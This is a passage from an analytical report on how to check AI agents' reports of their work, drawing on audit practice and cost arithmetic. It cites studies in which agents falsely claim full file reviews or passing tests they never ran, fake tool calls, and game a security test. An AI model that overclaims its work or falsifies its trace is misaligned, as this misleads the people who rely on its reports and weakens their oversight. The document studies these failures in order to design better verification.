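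*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to a program. Developers accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was more complex. Labelling a change as written by a person or an AI had no detectable effect.

These results suggest two additions to the procedure. The reviewer should open at least two kinds of record for each important claim, such as the test output and the version history, and write down the evidence that settled it. A comment like "The approach looks sensible" doesn't count. The person running the procedure can also plant a known error in a copy of the file, for example by changing the number of skipped tests from 24 to zero. If reviewers miss it, their approval of other files is less reliable.

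### Whether fluent documentation proves anything

A thorough audit file takes people many hours to write, and faking one can end a career, as Heber Maughan's case shows. Such a file is therefore some evidence that somebody did the work. An agent can write an equally thorough file in seconds without doing the work, so critics can argue that its file is much weaker evidence.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of jobs are done properly, and that auditors produce a clear file for 90% of good jobs and 20% of bad ones. A clear file then raises the chance that the job was good from 60% to 87%. If an agent produces a clear file for 95% of good jobs and 90% of bad ones, a clear file raises that chance only to 61%.

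There is good evidence that agents claim work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

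Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues suggest that as tasks get harder, doing the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it stays easy. They did not test whether training causes the false claims.

The objection is right that a fluent account adds almost nothing to the evidence that an agent did the work. But a clear file makes the agent's claims easier to refute. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, an agent reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only text searches of the test files and no test run. If the report had been required to give the command, the time and the number of tests, a reader could have looked for that entry in the log and found it missing. With only the vague claim, the reader has to search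 the whole log.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a better display made people surer of the wrong answers they accepted. A clear file can have the same effect if nobody opens the records behind it. The reply to the objection therefore holds only if someone checks at least some claims, and does so unpredictably. The PCAOB doesn't rely on the effort of writing audit papers either. Maughan needed little effort to make his backdated checklists, and inspectors caught him because they looked.

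An admitted gap is also more informative than a claim of success. It makes the report look worse, so an agent that is merely trying to appear successful has little reason to mention it. This fits the AgentSWE result, in which the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Admissions could become less informative if people rewarded caution for its own sake. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims would favour agents that leave things out.

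Programmers already discount the evidence an agent offers. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human one. Rahman and colleagues recommend that tools separate generated claims from evidence that a person has validated. A claim table could do this with one more column showing whether a program copied the fact from the trace, a person checked it, or only the agent stated it.

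The reply also depends on the trace being genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which agents tried to game a security test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. If an agent could have written to its own trace, a reviewer should treat the trace as part of the agent's account and look for records elsewhere, such as the database's own log or the supplier's copy of an invoice.

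## What meeting the test costs

An agent has to write the records behind its claims, someone has to store them, and a reviewer has to spend time reading them. The hours people spend on this come out of other work. Agents have made writing and storage very easy, but reading still needs a person, so how much an agent documents should usually depend on how much of the reader's time it will take.

### Writing and storing the file

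Suppose the report, claim table and decision notes for one job come to 2,500 words, or roughly 3,500 tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers charge for. At an assumed price of £40 per million tokens, the agent writes them for 14p. An auditor might need most of a day to write the same documents.

Recording the evidence during the work also adds almost no running time or storage. Zhu and Chang found that their signed receipts for simulated hotel sales added 0.021% to the model's running time. The log in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which shows whether anyone has altered it, adds a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the 2,600 entries in the online shop's trace, that would come to about an eighth of a second and 1.3 megabytes.

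Programs can also check stored records quickly. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attach to each claim a receipt that identifies the source passage, its version and the run that produced the claim. Rechecking the stored receipts took 1.31 milliseconds per run, while repeating the run took 16.88 seconds, nearly 13,000 times as long. But rechecking mainly establishes that nobody has altered or swapped the records. In a small trial, although the program rejected all 144 records that the researchers had tampered with, its word-matching rule accepted all 16 claims they had worded to fool it.

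Meeting the test takes more work if the agent leaves linking its evidence to its verdicts until later. *Towards ProofWeave* (2026) gives illustrative figures for one project in which an agent audits code. Someone who matches evidence to verdicts afterwards may face up to 10,201 candidate links for each verdict, compared with only one if the system records the link at the time.

Paragraph .14 of AS 1215 requires auditors to keep their papers for seven years from the date they let the company use the audit report. An agent's files would take up little space over that period. *Where Did My Tokens Go* (2026), which describes a system that lets customers check a model supplier's bills, reports that a full trace takes about 409 KiB for a request with 64 model calls. A company that ran 1,000 such requests a month for seven years would accumulate about 33 GiB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.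 Keeping a reduced evidence record instead would save 29% of that, which is too little to justify the risk of discarding something a reader later needs.

Deciding who may see a file takes more work than any other part of storing it. A file on supplier payments contains bank details and prices, and a trace may contain passwords. Zhu and Chang's receipts can prove a buyer's gain only if an auditor can read the buyer's private valuation, so they encrypt it for the auditor. They leave open who should hold the key in a real deployment, who may authorise its use and when someone should delete the data. People have to settle such questions and maintain the answers for as long as the file exists.

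No rule sets a retention period for most agent work. The online shop could reasonably keep the file on its tax change for as long as the tax authority can question the invoices, and delete the file on its spelling corrections after a few months.

### Reading it

Bamber and Ramsay put the share of audit managers' time that goes to reviewing working papers at more than half. In their study, 35 managers and 39 senior auditors at one firm reviewed a set of invented working papers. The figure predates the PCAOB, and because it covers only managers, it doesn't give the share of all audit hours that goes to documentation.

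Firms had tried to cut this time by telling senior auditors to look for mechanical errors and managers to look for conceptual ones. According to Bamber and Ramsay, earlier research found that specialising in this way made reviews less effective. Giving the arithmetic to a program and the judgments to a person divides the work in a similar way. This split has the advantage that a program won't get tired and skip a row, but a person who never sees the arithmetic may miss a conceptual error that shows up in it, such as a total that includes the wrong companies.

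The best recent evidence for agent work comes from pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. It also cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people who get involved often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

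Other measurements seem to show the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every quarter studied. The paper suggests that developers have become better at prompting agents and evaluating their output. Skipped reviews could also explain some of the speed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of the projects that received agents' pull requests in May 2025 merged all of them without review, though the share had fallen to 13% by February 2026.

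Average review time may hide most of the effort. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests tend to end in either an instant merge or repeated rounds of failed revision, while human pull requests are spread more gradually between those extremes. A project that budgets for the average agent pull request will therefore set aside too much time for most of them and far too little for a few.

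None of these studies measures how many minutes a reviewer spends, which is the number someone deciding how much to document would most want. Rounds and comments are only rough substitutes, and the time before a merge includes nights and weekends. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers to rank eight activities by the time each took, with 1 for the most. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes (6.06 on average) than for human-written ones (5.25). So reviewers divide their time differently when an AI wrote the code, but we can't tell from the ranks whether they spend more time in total.

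### What auditors learned from a shorter deadline

The PCAOB cut the time for assembling an audit file from 45 days to 14. Its analysis of the cost, which the SEC published in 2024, gives no dollar figure. The board expected the economic effects of the whole package of changes, both costs and benefits, to be "relatively modest", especially at firms that already closed their files quickly and had partners review the work. It added that existing rules could help limit the cost of the shorter deadline, since auditors must finish the audit before they release the report and only have to assemble the file afterward.

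Before the change, some of the largest firms required their American teams to close files within 10 days, while others allowed 30 to 45. Some foreign affiliates had a limit of two days. Smaller firms generally allowed the full 45, and the board suspected that some took that long only because the rule allowed it.

The board expected costs to be highest at firms whose working arrangements actually needed the 45 days. Those firms would have to change the order of their work, move staff or buy software. Firms that still used paper might need more help, and audits involving several firms could be awkward if their systems didn't connect. One commenter said that firms with their own audit software would have to reprogram and test it. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents auditors of American public companies, supported the 14 days but warned that some firms would need time to change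 their systems, "practices and behaviors".

Another commenter compared the change to the SEC's shortening of the deadlines for companies' annual reports in the 2000s. The commenter cited research that found cuts of more than 15 days had led to costly misstatements, and argued by analogy that firms needing more than 29 days to close a file would probably face real costs. The board rejected the comparison because a company rushing to file its annual report is still preparing the figures, while an auditor closing a file has already finished the audit.

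Commenters also worried that faster filing might make auditors assemble papers when they should be starting other audits. The board conceded that some auditors might spend the time before the report's release tidying papers instead of testing accounts, though it expected existing rules to limit this.

The amendment didn't require auditors to write anything new, so the argument was only about people's schedules. An agent that records its work as it goes doesn't have this scheduling problem, but its reviewer does. If the online shop wants Tom Reid to read the tax change before it goes live, somebody has to keep an hour of his day free, however quickly the agent produced the file.

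*Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of over 700 auditors. On average, they worked five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the peak of the busy season. For auditors this overworked, an hour spent on the file probably means an hour less on the audit, or an hour of worse work. This is the best support for the commenters who told the PCAOB in 2004 that recording every passing conclusion would be "needless and costly work". The UK regulator has since made a similar point about documenting AI tools.

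Too much required paperwork can also affect the quality of thinking. The 2024 analysis cites research suggesting that auditors who work through a strict checklist may exercise less sceptical judgment. However, the Journal of Accountancy (2017) reports that many practitioners find that thorough documentation doesn't put an audit over budget and can make it more efficient. The passage gives no measurements, and the magazine belongs to a profession whose standards require the documentation. Both claims could be true, since writing down a plan may save more time than it takes, while ticking boxes saves none.

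### How the form of a memo changes judgments

A file's layout can also lead its readers to the wrong conclusion. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) tested this in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, using a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud. The case was about the company's control environment, meaning the attitudes and arrangements that make fraud harder.

The auditors in the experiment had to justify their judgments in one of three formats. A supporting memo sets out the evidence for the writer's judgment, a balanced memo gives evidence on both sides, and a component memo lists the important positive and negative evidence for each part of the task. Auditors who wrote component memos thought the company's controls were more likely to prevent fraud than the others did. The choice of memo could also affect the judgments of auditors who reviewed the work.

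This result is surprising because the component memo looks like the most careful format. Agoglia and colleagues' explanation is that most facts about most companies are favourable, even when someone is committing fraud. A writer who works through every component lists many good points and few bad ones, and that imbalance affects the judgment.

An agent's claim table has the same weakness. In the duplicate payments example, six of the nine rows read "Supported", and a finance manager who counts them may think the job is two-thirds certain. But the "Partial" row covers 12,326 payments and the "Not tested" row another 310, while the six supported rows mostly describe the same 37 pairs. The agent should put the rows that could change the reader's decision at the top, and never summarise the table as "six of nine claims supported". The experiment didn't test claim tables, so the size of the effect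 on them is unknown, but reordering the rows takes no extra work.

Writing a detailed file may help the person who writes it. *Audit Documentation Methods* reports an experiment prompted by the view that the PCAOB's 2004 standard had led firms to use more detailed working papers and fewer summary memos. Auditors who prepared detailed papers spent more time on the task, and those who spent more time found more errors and were better at recognising a suspicious pattern. The benefit seems to come from time spent with the evidence, which nobody at the company spends when an agent writes the file. Ruth Adeyemi would once have learned how her group's suppliers bill it by checking the payments herself, but she won't learn that from a table of 37 rows.

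Having to give reasons doesn't reliably improve judgment either. *Justification and Self Review* (2009) reports an experiment in which inexperienced auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they liked the client, and requiring them to justify their assessments wasn't enough to remove the bias. Requiring an agent to write decision notes may likewise not improve its decisions.

### A break-even rule

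These costs and benefits fit into one inequality. A fuller record pays for itself when

P < n × ΔR + Δp × L

where

- P is the cost of producing the record, including the time a person spends specifying it
- n is the number of people who will later read it
- ΔR is the review cost it saves each of them
- Δp is the fall in the chance that someone accepts a wrong conclusion
- L is the loss if they do.

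All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as pounds.

P may be days of work for an auditor but only a few pence and some of the delegator's time for an agent, so even a small benefit can justify an agent's record. But ΔR can be negative. If a forty-page report takes each of five readers 20 minutes longer than a two-page one and gives them no useful information, it wastes 100 minutes of their time, which matters far more than the pound or so it cost to write.

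Δp can easily be zero, because a better record prevents a mistake only if the reader uses it. In the web-browsing studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught about the same number of wrong answers with the improved display as with the ordinary trace. Anyone who counts a benefit should be able to say which mistake the reader would catch, and how.

A file usually has fewer readers than its writer imagines, and many files never have a second one. An unlikely reader may still matter if the loss is large. Eckstein, a risk-management adviser writing for ICAEW, says that when an audit firm has to defend itself against a claim, the only evidence on file is often what the client supplied, with nothing to show what the auditors thought of it or how long they spent on it. She warns that firms without thorough records made at the time can face significant hidden costs. A one-in-a-thousand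 chance of a £500,000 claim adds £500 to the right-hand side, if the record would win the case.

For code, Yang and colleagues' average of 12.7 minutes to handle a disputed claim is a low estimate of L because it covers only errors that a user caught. An error that reaches customers will generally cause a larger loss.

### The rule and the duplicate payments

The value of the longer report on duplicate payments depends on what Adeyemi would have done with the short one. Suppose her time costs £1 a minute. She needs ten minutes to read the report and its claim table, and four minutes to open the documents for one pair of payments. The four minutes are a guess, though people in the web-browsing studies took about that long to find an error. The fuller record costs £20 to produce, for the extra tokens and the 15 minutes Adeyemi spends writing the instructions.

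With the short report, she would reopen all 37 flagged pairs if she were careful, which takes 4 × 37 = 148 minutes. That is a low estimate because the short report doesn't list the pairs. With the fuller report, she can open the three undecided pairs and a random eight of the 34 that the agent decided. That takes 10 + 4 × (3 + 8) = 54 minutes and saves 94 minutes, worth £94.

Sampling is less thorough than opening everything. If the agent got three of the 34 decided pairs wrong, the chance that her eight include none of them is

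(26 × 25 × 24) / (34 × 33 × 32) ≈ 43%

so she would catch at least one about 57% of the time. If she does catch one, she should open the other 26, which takes another 104 minutes.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent made three such mistakes and a 90% chance that it made none. Suppose also that each mistake leads the group to ask a supplier for a refund it isn't owed, which costs £100 in correspondence and apologies. The expected cost of missing the mistakes is 0.1 × 0.43 × £300, or about £13. The expected cost of the extra opening is 0.1 × 0.57 × £104, or about £6. Together, these costs reduce the £94 to £75, which is still well above the £20 that the record cost.

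Mistakes are more expensive among the five pairs that the agent cleared as repeat orders. If one of those is really a duplicate, the group loses the average duplicate payment, about £2,900, and the supplier has little reason to mention it. Opening a pair costs £4, so a cleared pair is worth opening if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.14%. For one of the 29 reported duplicates, where a mistake costs only £100, the chance would have to be above 4%. Adeyemi should therefore open all five repeat orders and three of the duplicates, which takes the same 54 minutes as opening eight pairs chosen at random from all 34.

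A busier Adeyemi would have glanced at the short report for a minute and believed it. For her, the fuller report adds 53 minutes of reading, and the rule becomes

£20 < −£53 + Δp × L

If the three undecided pairs are all duplicates, L is £5,700, since the short report leaves them out and she would never ask for the money. The fuller report is then worth having if it raises her chance of pursuing those payments by more than 73 / 5,700, or about 1.3 percentage points. It surely does, because its summary lists them and includes a request for her to get the missing invoices. This calculation leaves out anything hidden in Calder Fittings' 310 payments, which could only strengthen the case for the fuller report.

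If the undecided payments had been worth £50 in total, no improvement in her chances could have justified an hour of reading and preparation. The short report would then have been the right one, once the agent had removed the false claim that everything else was clean, because an accurate report takes no more work than an inaccurate one of the same length.

### Other ways to spend the money

The fuller record costs £74, counting £20 for the record itself and £54 for 54 minutes of reading. For about the same amount, Adeyemi could instead pay for a second agent to redo the job, an automated check of the first report, or a short report with the trace kept in case it is needed.

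**A second independent run.** The second agent receives the same request without seeing the first agent's work, and a program compares the two lists. Adeyemi then opens only the pairs on which they disagree. How well this works depends on how often the second run repeats the first one's mistakes. If the first agent got three pairs wrong and the second repeats each mistake with probability *r*, independently, the comparison exposes at least one of them with probability 1 − *r*³. When *r* is 50%, that probability is 88%, compared with 57% for the random sample. When *r* is 90%, it is 27%. The second run is more likely than the sample to expose a mistake as long as *r* is below about 76%.

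Two runs of one model on the same blurred invoice may well repeat the same mistake, so the second run should use another model or another method, such as a search by invoice number. If both agents receive the same export and it leaves out Calder's payments, neither run will check them. A second run also can't be used to check work that changes something outside the computer, such as paying suppliers, because it would pay them twice.

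**An automated checker.** Yang and colleagues' detector caught about 87% of unfaithful claims, and running it on one more report takes almost no human time. Zhu and Chang's verifier is faster still, at 734 microseconds for a simulated sale. But somebody first has to write and test the rules for such a verifier. If that takes 40 hours and the checker then saves ten minutes a job, the company recovers the time after 240 jobs. Adeyemi runs this search four times a year, so that would take 60 years. A software team with hundreds of agent changes a week would recover the time in days.

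A short report with the trace kept in reserve takes almost no extra time until someone has a question. If reconstructing the work from the trace would take three hours and there is a one-in-fifty chance that anyone will need to, the expected time is 3.6 minutes. A fuller report that takes five minutes longer to read would therefore take more time on average. This calculation fails when the question is about a reason the agent never recorded, because three hours with the trace may not answer it. The agent should therefore still write decision notes, which take only a few tokens, and keep them out of the short report.

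| Option | Best for | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller record | Work that depends on judgment and that other people will rely on | The school breakfast review; the sales tax change | It helps only if someone opens the evidence |
| Second independent run | Cheap, repeatable work with answers that a program can compare | Matching payments; copying dates out of contracts | Both runs can share a mistake or a gap in the data |
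| Automated checker | Large numbers of similar jobs with complete traces | A software team's daily code changes | It is poor at noticing choices that the report omits |
| Short report, trace in reserve | Low-stakes work that is easy to inspect and undo | Spelling corrections on the help pages | Reasons that nobody recorded are lost |

Adeyemi can also combine the options. For the payments, a second run with a different matching rule is probably the best check on the 34 decided pairs, and would leave her perhaps five or six disagreements to examine. But it can't show that 310 payments are missing or that three invoices need chasing. For that she needs the sentences about those gaps in the fuller report, which take less than a minute to read.
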